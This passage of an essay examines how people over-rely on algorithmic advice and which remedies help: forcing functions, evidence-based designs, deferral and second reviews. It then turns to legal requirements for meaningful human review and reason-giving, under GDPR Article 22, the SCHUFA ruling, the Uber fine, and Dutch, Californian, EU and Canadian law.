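Reviewers may not use this information well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined one assessment based on photographs with another based on specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. When participants saw that the assessments agreed, they followed the advice more often, including when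 it was wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change participants' decisions.

This online experiment was about different kinds of input, so it is only indirect evidence about equally accurate models. The researchers also deliberately made agreement uninformative, whereas in practice disagreement often means the case is harder. Still, Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which a conflicting second opinion reduced reliance on both right and wrong advice. They suggest showing the separate outputs only when they conflict, and stating what the conflict means for reliability. An agency could also send those cases for a fuller review, which doesn't depend on how a hurried reviewer reads the screen. It should not treat agreement as confirmation, because two models trained on the same attendance records would both give Maya too high a risk score when the card reader broke.

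### When explanations help

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand the system. Explanations are the usual remedy of the second kind, and they have a poor record. In the research that Mishra and colleagues review, explanations often led people to accept more advice without getting better at telling right advice from wrong, and in some experiments they increased reliance on wrong advice. A meta-analysis found that showing an explanation with the prediction improved performance no more than showing the prediction alone.

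Participants in Mishra and colleagues' study made more accurate decisions with explanations, but the same problem could still have been present. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time alone, and who receives advice that is right 75 per cent of the time, will usually improve by following it more often, even if she cannot spot any of its mistakes. She will also repeat more of those mistakes, which average accuracy does not show.

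*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, if software tells a benefits clerk that the payslip on page 3 shows an income above the limit, she can check that in a minute instead of spending half an hour on the whole claim. She couldn't check a statement that the claim resembles earlier fraudulent ones.

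*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments that fit this pattern. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. In both, full explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions the most, and partial explanations reduced it more than no explanation did. Participants could check the explanation against the network or sentence in front of them, but a judge usually can't check a prediction about next year this way.

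An explanation might also help someone who rejects good advice too readily. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, on the hypothesis that this would reduce needless rejections without increasing overreliance as much.

### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who has already seen an algorithm's output can't easily tell what she would have thought without it. An organisation can therefore have her record a judgement first, then show her the output and let her revise. Where the organisation can observe what later happened, it can also compare that with her first judgement, the output and her final decision to find out whether her revisions help.

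Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this practice as one of three *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that interrupt quick judgement and prompt analytical thinking. Doctors already used such steps, including checklists and pauses before a diagnosis. The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. Some participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

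The forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with showing everything at once, but did not eliminate it. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't, so they may give the least help to the reviewers who need it most. *AI Watchdog* reports that in a later experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 participants' decisions, particularly among those who like effortful thinking less.

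Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the model's recommendation can also make them reject good advice. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in their research review, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, that people who decide first may accept less advice whether or not it is correct. Suppose a doctor receives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and judging first leads her to reject three more of the ten wrong ones and six more of the 90 right ones. Her rejection rate rises much more for wrong advice than for right advice, but she makes three more mistakes overall. The practice is therefore best suited to work in which reviewers are about as good as the model or have relevant information that the model lacks.

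Having the reviewer make her own judgment before she sees the recommendation also takes time. In one experiment that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, participants under time pressure answered faster when they saw the recommendation first, with about the same accuracy.

### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, proposed *evaluative AI*, in which the user chooses which options to consider and the system supplies evidence for and against each, instead of recommending an answer and then defending it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with ordinary explainable AI, in which the user can only react to a recommendation. *A Beautiful Mind* (2025) calls the approach "pre-conclusive" because people use the system while reasoning but reach the conclusion themselves.

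An administrator reviewing Maya's bursary would then see evidence for and against continuing the payments instead of a score of 0.7. The evidence against might be poor attendance, and the evidence for might be exam passes and records of paid shifts. She would have to draw the conclusion herself, so she couldn't cite the output as her reason. But the choice and order of the evidence could still mislead her. The position paper *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research programme for building such systems on computational argumentation, which represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form a computer can process.

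Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea on 290 people in the United Kingdom, who judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. They separated how well participants told true themes from false ones from how much evidence participants required. Let *H* be the share of true themes a person accepts, *F* the share of false themes she accepts, and *Z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

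sensitivity = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A lower criterion means that she accepts a theme on less evidence. For example, a hypothetical fraud analyst with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 0 who reviews 100 guilty and 100 innocent people would accuse 69 of the guilty and 31 of the innocent. If her criterion fell by 0.34, she would accuse 80 of the guilty and 44 of the innocent. Her correct decisions would fall only from 138 to 136, so her accuracy would barely change despite the 13 extra false accusations.

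Accuracy did not differ significantly between Benk and Miller's groups. But compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Among participants who saw evidence without a recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, a difference that chance could explain. These participants took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

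Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". That may be too strong, because participants without AI were very cautious, with a criterion of about 1.16, and tended to miss true themes. The recommendations moved people towards a neutral criterion. This shift is more worrying for accusations than for medical screening, where a missed case may be worse than a needless test. The participants were solving word puzzles, so the result only suggests how investigators might behave.

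Clinicians in an experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues did best when AI gave them a recommendation. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health organisations decided whether simulated injured patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They saw no AI support, an AI summary of the patient's condition, or the summary followed by a recommendation. The recommendations were right three-quarters of the time. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendation as with no support. The summary alone made no statistically detectable difference.

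This is evidence against removing recommendations, but it is weaker than it looks. The two kinds of AI support did not differ detectably, and clinicians had often answered before the recommendation appeared. A correct recommendation appeared in 203 decisions, but the clinician then switched from a wrong answer to a right one in only 15 of them. Much of the improvement may therefore have had other causes, such as chance.

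One compromise is for the algorithm to describe a feature of the case without telling the reviewer what to do. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports a web experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. A biased algorithm's recommendations led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm gave descriptive flags instead, participants' decisions were as unbiased as those made without advice. Flags would presumably also make good advice less influential.

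### Cases that the model passes to people

Mishra and colleagues cite 106 experiments in which, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This suggests that an organisation might do better by dividing cases between them. In *learning to defer*, a model decides the cases in which its measured confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. The organisation sets the *coverage*, the share of cases that the model decides alone.

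A system that passes low-confidence cases to people directs their attention to cases that are difficult for the model, but not necessarily to those where the model is missing a decisive fact. Meehl's forecast about the man with a broken leg could have had high confidence, in which case the system would not have passed it to a person.

In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) examined which cases three deferral methods pass to humans. In a set of chest X-rays, about 3 per cent of the training images showed a collapsed lung. At 90 per cent coverage, the methods deferred between 38 and 48 per cent of the images with that condition. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 320 show a collapsed lung, and a method passes 1,000 scans to radiologists. If it defers 48 per cent of the collapsed-lung scans, about 155 of the 1,000 will show the condition. That seems useful,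 because radiologists would see it in about 15 per cent of their cases instead of 3.

Deferral also risks giving people an unexpectedly lopsided set of cases. When the researchers made one class of galaxy photographs rare in the training data, that class made up about 90 per cent of the images that two of the methods deferred. They then asked 226 online participants to classify 150 galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants classified 72 per cent of smooth galaxies correctly when half the images were smooth, but only 62 per cent when nine in ten were. After many identical answers in a row, they were more likely to switch to a wrong one, perhaps because they expected a more even mix.

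Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They also cite earlier research in which showing people the model's prediction for a deferred case shifted their judgement towards it, so an organisation should probably withhold that prediction. Their own participants were volunteers who received no feedback, and radiologists who know how common a disease is may react differently.

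### Reasons for agreement and second reviews

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they departed from the state's recommendation. An organisation can remove this imbalance by requiring a reason for every decision. The care coordinator in the earlier example spends 240 minutes a week on her 50 patients, mostly documenting ten overrides. A five-minute note on every patient would take 250 minutes, and agreeing with the software would no longer save her any work. The note should cite something in the patient's file other than the software's output, since "the software recommended discharge" only repeats that output.

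There is little experimental support for requiring such reasons. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists asking people why they accept or reject an output among the forcing methods that have reduced overreliance, but also warns that too much disruption can harm performance. Mastrianni and colleagues mention ophthalmologists who disliked a system that made them justify certain decisions because it added steps to their work. Reviewers in a busy office may soon start writing stock phrases as their reasons, and a language model can write a plausible reason for a reviewer who has not opened the file.

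Reviewing a random sample of cases where the decision-maker agreed with the output would expose such notes, along with otherwise hidden mistakes. The second reviewer should not see the output or the first decision, because she may follow them too.

The sample has to be large enough to find rare mistakes. Suppose an insurer's clerks and software agree on 3,000 claims a month and are wrong on 60 of them (2 per cent). A random sample of 50 would contain none of these errors about 36 per cent of the time. A sample of 150 would miss them all only about 5 per cent of the time, but at 20 minutes a claim it would take 50 hours to review.

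A second reviewer who disagrees may be the one who is wrong. Even without software, Harris County's magistrates often disagreed with one another about similar cases. The insurer therefore needs a comparison, such as second reviews of claims that clerks decided without the software. If second reviewers disagree with those decisions just as often, the disagreement probably reflects differences between people rather than the software.

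## Rules that require a human to judge the case

An organisation can drop second reviews, like most of the practices above, when they become expensive, but it has less choice if the law requires a person to judge the case. Such laws need a test for whether a person made the decision or only signed it. A decision passes if it had what lawyers call *meaningful human involvement*, which roughly means review by a person with the information, competence and authority to change the outcome. Courts and regulators have argued most about the test in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

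### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators and courts read this as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. If Maya's college were in the EU and its software stopped bursaries automatically, the college would probably need one of the exceptions described below. If the college used the same score only to choose whom to invite to a study-skills class, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply.

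The line between a serious effect and a trivial one is hard to draw. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to draw it for the country's tax office, which uses software to select tax returns for checking. In its view, an ordinary check does not normally affect a taxpayer significantly, and neither does a higher chance that somebody finds a mistake in the return. It takes a different view if the office keeps the risk label and shares it with other agencies, or if the software selects the same people every year. For example, chronically ill people on low incomes may claim large deductions for care costs each year, so a rule that looks for large deductions would keep selecting them.

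Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* sets out three exceptions to the prohibition. An organisation may fully automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law permits it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making* explains that, under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

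If a person judges the case before the decision takes effect, Article 22 doesn't apply. Otherwise the organisation needs an exception, and offering a review afterwards does not supply one, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told the tax office. A later review also protects people less, because the money may already have stopped and they have to know that they can ask for one. A Dutch survey published in April 2026 found that nearly two in five residents did not know they had this right, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital marketing.

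### When a score is already the decision

Suppose a bank buys credit scores from an agency, and its loan officers refuse nearly everyone with a low score. The agency can tell a rejected applicant that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that a person made the decision. If both replies were valid, nobody would be responsible for an automated decision, even though the score had determined the result.

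The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this division in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the information behind the score. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The Dutch government explained in a letter to parliament that Article 22 therefore applies if the decision on an application depends mainly on the score, even when a human takes the final decision.

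The court's main reason was that, if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use Article 22 against the agency, and the bank usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. But the ruling makes the agency's legal position depend on how its customers use its scores. If the agency sells the same score to two banks, it might be making an automated decision in one case but not the other.

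The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, and how often officers agree with the scores is an imperfect measure of reliance. Suppose 200 applicants fall below the bank's cut-off and officers refuse 196 of them. If similar officers who never saw the scores would have refused 190 of the same 200 applicants, the scores changed few decisions. If they would have refused only 120, the scores account for about 76 refusals. The bank could find out by giving some officers the files without the scores, much as the college admissions experiment varied which score officers saw.

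### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for suspending drivers without human involvement. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It dated its decision 17 August and confirmed it publicly on 21 August, as Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

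Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software monitored how drivers drove and how customers rated them. It shut a driver's account when ratings fell too low or when it found signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours that raised the fare or trips that the driver accepted without meaning to complete them. The driver could then no longer earn money through Uber. (*Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (DutchNews, 2026) dates the events from 2020, but Reuters and PPC Land both give 2018.)

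The authority found that no human took part in decisions to temporarily deactivate drivers suspected of fraud, or to temporarily or permanently deactivate drivers with low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. According to PPC Land, the authority says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

Uber disputes much of this. Sterling reports that, according to the company, suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, it never permanently removed a driver for fraud without human review, and it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. DutchNews quotes the company as saying that it *no longer* automates them, which would suggest that it once did. DutchNews takes its quotation secondhand from Reuters, so the flat denial is probably more accurate.

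The dispute over permanent deactivations is factual, and records of who did what should be able to settle it. The dispute over temporary suspensions is partly legal. Uber does not claim that a person approved each suspension, so much depends on whether a short one affects a driver significantly. A driver who usually earns €120 a day loses €360 if suspended for three days, but may hardly notice losing access for an hour at night. The regulators stress that blocked drivers lost their income at once, but they have not published how long the suspensions lasted.

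Uber also calls the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers one year and leaves out drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority has not published its own total. The fine is large in large part because Uber is a large company. The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was about €1.78 billion, and the fine was a little under half of that.

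Uber has appealed, so the findings may be overturned. It is still contesting two earlier Dutch fines that resulted from the same complaint.

### What Uber's reviewers had to prove

Five years earlier, in March 2021, an Amsterdam court found that there was enough human intervention in Uber's decision to remove four drivers for alleged fraud, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. The drivers had argued that software made the decision. Uber answered that its software only detected possible fraud, and that two employees of its risk team had to agree before the company removed anyone.

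This is compatible with the regulator's later decision, because the court was considering permanent removal for fraud and the regulator's finding on fraud concerns only temporary suspension. Software could have temporarily blocked a driver's account before two people decided to close it permanently.

The 2021 ruling is still weak evidence that the two employees did much. The legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021) points out that under Dutch civil procedure, a court can treat a statement as established if the other side does not contest it. A driver can't easily contest an account of what happened in an office he has never seen, so this seemingly neutral rule favours the company that holds the records.

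The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the dispute in April 2023. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* reports that there were no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had contacted a driver after a temporary block, talked to him and then decided whether to close his account. One example of a driver who had kept his account after such a conversation would have been better evidence of real review than any description of the procedure. The court ordered Uber to give drivers the personal data behind the decisions, so that they could check whether it was accurate and whether Uber had used it lawfully.

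### Advisers and the Austrian employment service

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned to estimate each jobseeker's chance of finding work and sort people into three groups to guide what support they should get. An adviser would meet the jobseeker and could change the group. The data protection authority stopped the project in 2020, but the Federal Administrative Court found it lawful that December, largely because advisers would make the final decision.

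In December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court held that the lower court had to examine more closely how far the score would determine what advisers did. An adviser who has the last word may still simply follow the score. The Dutch authority cites the case for the safeguard that an organisation must train and instruct its staff not to adopt the algorithm's results uncritically.

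A court can easily check whether staff were trained, because there are manuals and attendance lists, but the evidence that training prevents automation bias is weak. The adviser's conversation with the jobseeker is probably a stronger safeguard, because the adviser may learn something that the model doesn't contain, such as a job offer that depends on finding childcare.

### Who counts as a reviewer

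Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft published in March 2025, gives the fullest description of a qualifying reviewer. The reviewer must consider all the relevant factors, including any that the algorithm ignores. She needs the skills to make the decision and a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. She must also be free to overrule the algorithm, both formally and in practice. According to the authority's letter to the tax office, human intervention is meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences.

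In one of the draft's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because she clocked in late, and the reviewer sees that she had a dentist's appointment. In another, monitoring software attaches an alert to the wrong employee. The manager sees the mistake at once and has the formal authority to correct the record, but nobody has ever shown him how, so the worker is no better off.

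The final version of the guidance appeared in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists much the same elements, among them manageable workloads and real authority to override. The guidance is not a statute, and according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it leaves open when an output becomes a "decision" under Article 22 and when a decision affects somebody significantly.

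California's privacy regulator adopted a shorter test in 2025. It applies to significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, lending and health care, and businesses that already use automated tools for these decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act, which is separate from the GDPR, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use them to assign that oversight to suitable people.

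| Rule | Information | Competence | Power over the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guidance | Everything relevant, including what the person affected can add | Can make the decision and broadly understands the algorithm | Can overrule the algorithm, and does so when necessary |
| California's regulations | The output and any other relevant information | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision |
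| EU AI Act | Enough to understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Competence and training | Authority, and the means to disregard or reverse the output |

The definitions are similar, but their legal effects differ. In California, as under Article 22, a decision with a qualifying reviewer falls outside the rules on automated decisions. A Californian employer with such a reviewer need not offer applicants the notices and choices that those rules require. This gives an organisation a reason to add a reviewer, and an equally good reason to describe a weak review as a real one. The AI Act has no such exemption. An employer with a high-risk hiring system must provide oversight, and the system remains high-risk however good the oversight is.

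The AI Act is also the only one of the three to name automation bias in its text. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 22 applies in the meantime.

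Britain has loosened the prohibition but kept the idea of meaningful involvement. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it. In judging this, organisations must consider how far profiling produced the result, but the Act doesn't list what a reviewer must know or be able to do. Organisations can automate most significant decisions if they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. The limits are tighter where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records.

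The European Commission proposed a change in a similar direction in November 2025. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. It would also clarify that a company can automate a decision even if a human could have made it. A platform such as Uber could then argue more easily that its contracts with drivers require automated checks. Companies would still need a valid ground for automating and would still have to provide the safeguards.

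### Evidence that somebody really reviewed the case

The Dutch tax office told the authority, in answer to its questions, that more than three-quarters of its 100 or so selection tools involved human intervention. It reported none for almost 15 per cent and did not know for a few. The authority did not accept the first figure as proof of compliance. It told the office to examine whether the intervention was meaningful, and to change its working methods where it was not.

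The simplest measure the authority's draft suggests is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, but the draft treats it only as a starting point for further investigation. If software is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides it in those 20, a rate of 2 per cent. A careless reviewer who overrides 100 cases at random has a rate of 10 per cent, but on average corrects two errors and creates 98. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of cases is more informative, since no software is that accurate.

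An organisation can also test its reviewers by planting mistakes. Managers insert misleading data or false outputs and see whether reviewers notice. The draft compares this to mystery shopping, in which a company sends a pretend customer to test its staff. Managers can learn a good deal about a bad reviewer from five planted errors, because somebody who notices half of all errors would catch all five only about 3 per cent of the time. But a reviewer who rejected every output would also catch all five, so the test needs some correct outputs too. It also measures only the kinds of mistake that managers think of planting. A claim for £40,000 with a misplaced decimal point is easier to spot than a plausible score based on an old address. Managers also have to withdraw the false cases before anybody acts on them.

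Reviewers can also decide some cases without the algorithm, which lets the organisation compare their judgements with its outputs. The draft suggests mixing randomly chosen people with those the algorithm selected. A fraud investigator who knows that the software selected every file she receives has some reason to assume guilt. If one file in five was chosen at random, she has to examine each file before deciding.

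The authority sets no minimum review time, because a suitable length depends on the decision, but it suggests timing staff as they work through cases. It describes research by Ben Wagner on moderators who reviewed posts flagged by an algorithm on a large social network. They were badly paid, often had no legal or technical training, and typically had a few seconds for each post. Wagner concluded that part of their function was to give the impression that humans were in charge, when the moderators had very little control.

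Staff must also be able to disagree without fear. Poland's employment services used an algorithm to profile unemployed people, and advisers could correct its results. But their handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them that the ministry would check and that they would have to explain themselves. They rarely made corrections. The authority's advice could also discourage staff from disagreeing, since counting overrides and planting errors are forms of surveillance too. The authority admits in its draft that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm, and says that this depends on how managers carry it out and explain it.

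### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen showed that risk scores can change how people weigh risk, thinks most rules of this kind wrongly assume that reviewers will notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and compared what they require of people with the evidence on what people can do. He argues from this evidence that people mostly can't find and correct the mistakes reliably, even with explanations and warnings about automation bias.

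He also argues that the policies can do harm. An agency that wants to use a doubtful tool can point to the person who checks it, and the promise of a check makes the tool look safer than it is. When something goes wrong, that person can be blamed.

A caseworker who reviews 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each. If the software is wrong about three of them and she catches only two, the third becomes a scandal. Her name is on the file, although her managers chose the software, the cut-off and the number of files. The Dutch authority takes this danger seriously. In its draft, it cites a September 2024 discussion that included Green and Wagner, and warns that human intervention can become a "band-aid" on a process that is already broken.

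The evidence supports Green's first claim in many settings, but not all. Most bail judges made worse predictions when they overrode the algorithm, but Allegheny's hotline workers caught many faulty scores because they could open the family's records. A law that guarantees reviewers such access therefore requires oversight that people have shown they can provide. The rules in the table partly do this, since all of them require more than a person's presence. But none requires reviewers to actually catch mistakes, so an organisation could meet every requirement in the table with staff who make its decisions worse.

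Some defenders of human review say it has a purpose beyond catching mistakes. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, Reuben Binns connects human review with individual justice, the idea that a decision should respond to the circumstances of the person it concerns. The Dutch authority adopts a version of this idea, in which algorithms supply general patterns and people attend to the individual case. A driver whom Uber's software flagged for a suspected deliberate detour might have explained that the road was closed. He would have had a claim to be heard even if the software made fewer mistakes than the staff across all drivers.

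This is a good answer for a reviewer who hears from the driver, but it doesn't help one who sees only the score and the route. Many reviewers who meet the legal requirements may be in that position. Under the Dutch draft, reviewers *may* need to contact the person, and California's test doesn't mention such contact.

Green's point about blame also needs some qualification. Guillermo Lazcoz and Paul de Hert, in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* (2023), present human intervention as a protection against organisations that abdicate responsibility. In law it can work that way. Under the GDPR, the organisation answers for a sham review, and the Dutch authority fined Uber, not a member of its risk team. But Article 22 does not stop managers from disciplining the employee who signed. The authority says that employers should not punish reviewers for mistakes,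 but also that wrong decisions may have consequences for reviewers, and it leaves employers to work out the difference.

Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to show, with evidence the public can examine, that the algorithm suits the decision and that people can oversee it as the agency claims. Without that evidence, the agency could not use the algorithm. He does not conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. The Dutch authority also recommends testing a system with its reviewers before using it, and recording the results in a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to the people affected. When it questioned the tax office in 2025, fewer than one in ten of the office's selection tools belonged to a process that had undergone such an assessment.

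## Rules that require stated reasons and prior justification

A rule that puts a person in charge of a decision doesn't determine what reasons that person may give. Maya's college could have an administrator review every dropout score, and the administrator could still tell Maya only that the software gave her a score of 0.7.

Other rules govern the basis for a decision, whether a person or a program made it. They might require the college to give Maya its reasons for stopping her bursary, tell her what part the score played, or show, before using the software, that the practice was defensible. The college could do any one of these without doing the others.

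### Reasons for the decision

*Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019) is Canada's leading judgment on the reasons officials give for their decisions. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. In 2014, the registrar of citizenship cancelled his citizenship certificate, relying on an exception for the children of foreign governments' employees. The Supreme Court of Canada held that this was unreasonable because the registrar had not dealt with strong arguments that the exception covers only people with diplomatic immunity.

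The court held that where the law requires reasons, the official's own reasons must justify the decision. A justification that somebody could give afterwards is not enough, and judges should not normally supply reasons that the official left out. The reasons must also address the main points raised by the person affected, and be fuller when the decision does serious harm. An agency that follows an accurate model could therefore reach the right result and still lose in court if its reasons were inadequate. However, Canadian law does not require reasons for every decision.

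In 2026 the *Italian Journal of Public Law* published experts' answers to a set of hypothetical cases under eleven legal systems. In *Case 1*, Zußner and Wang (2026) and experts on the other nine systems consider a restaurant owner who applies online for a €5,000 pandemic bonus. The platform blocks her application and tells her she is ineligible, without giving a reason. The office then says the block counts as a formal refusal. None of the experts thinks that using an algorithm would prevent a court from reviewing the refusal, but they disagree about the legal consequences of failing to give reasons.

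| Legal system | Effect of giving no reasons |
|---|---|
| Germany | The refusal is defective, but the office can supply reasons during an appeal or in court. If the applicant proves ineligible, the refusal stands. |
| France | The refusal is void if it doesn't disclose that it rests on algorithmic processing. |
| EU institutions | The refusal breaches the duty to give reasons, and the applicant's right to a hearing. |
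| United Kingdom | There is no general duty to give reasons, but fairness would probably require them here. |
| United States | The applicant may have a right to know the grounds, but may not be able to show the kind of injury that lets her sue. |

The German approach uses reasons mainly to check the result. The applicant learns whether she made a mistake on the form, but the refusal can be upheld for a reason that played no part in it. Under the French rule, a correct refusal can be void, but a notice that mentions the algorithm may comply without giving a good reason. The applicant can then ask for the data, the parameters and their weights.

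De Bellis, in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares how courts in different countries would treat a case with higher stakes. A data-mining program produces a demand for more tax and a penalty for fraud, although the taxpayer's income and tax are the same as the year before. The authority offers no reason except that it used the program. Courts in Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain would probably annul the demand because it lacks reasons. In Germany and Estonia the problem would be lack of proof, and a German criminal court trying the fraud charge could not use the algorithm as evidence.

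These predictions are about an invented notice that contains almost nothing. A real notice would more likely say "your deductions are unusually high for your income", and the answers do not show whether that would be enough.

A real Estonian judgment deals more directly with the choice of an objective function. The Estonian contribution to *Case 3* (Zußner, 2026) describes a 2023 dispute over how an authority placed pupils in schools. The complaint was that the placements served the schools, for instance by spreading pupils evenly among them, rather than the children. The Tallinn Administrative Court held that an authority is responsible for the parameters it gives to an algorithm. If it sets the task wrongly, the result is also wrong and the authority must correct it. On this reasoning, a council that wanted a clinic for elderly people near the harbour could not defend choosing Station by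 showing that the solver had made no mistake.

Austrian judges who hear an appeal against an automated decision may not simply adopt its result. They must establish the facts themselves and explain their decision in the individual case, but they need not explain the system's source code.

### When a policy replaces discretion

An official who gives a clear reason can also act unlawfully if she refused to consider anything else. When a statute gives her discretion, she may not *fetter* it, meaning she may not follow a policy so rigidly that she never considers whether a case deserves an exception.

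The standard British authority is *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology* (1970). The ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, and argued that the ministry could not use a fixed threshold to reject them. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid explained that a department with many similar applications may have a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it will listen to anyone with something new to say.

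A cut-off score is a policy of this kind. If the same principle governed the college, it could normally stop bursaries for students who score above 0.6, but somebody would have to consider what Maya says about her night shifts. That person could still refuse her, as the ministry refused British Oxygen. This freedom to refuse leaves room for the general rules that Schauer defends. It also makes it fairly easy to pretend to have considered her case, since a court can't always tell from a polite refusal letter whether the writer had an open mind.

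German law removes the problem for some decisions by forbidding full automation. According to the German analysis in *Case 1*, an agency may fully automate a decision only if it has neither discretion nor room for judgement, so that the facts lead to one lawful result. A bonus with precise conditions could qualify, but assigning teachers to schools could not, because officials must judge who suits which post. *Case 1* questions whether machine learning is worth the trouble under this rule, since an ordinary if-then program can do everything the rule permits. The prohibition covers only full automation, so when an official approves a model's recommendations, the ordinary duties apply instead.

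Estonia has a similar prohibition, and challengers backed by a non-governmental organisation invoked it against permits to fell forests. But the forestry authority had not used AI, and its electronic tools left its staff free to decide. The court also said that an authority must answer for its decision even if a computer program proposed it.

### What a judge may do with a risk score

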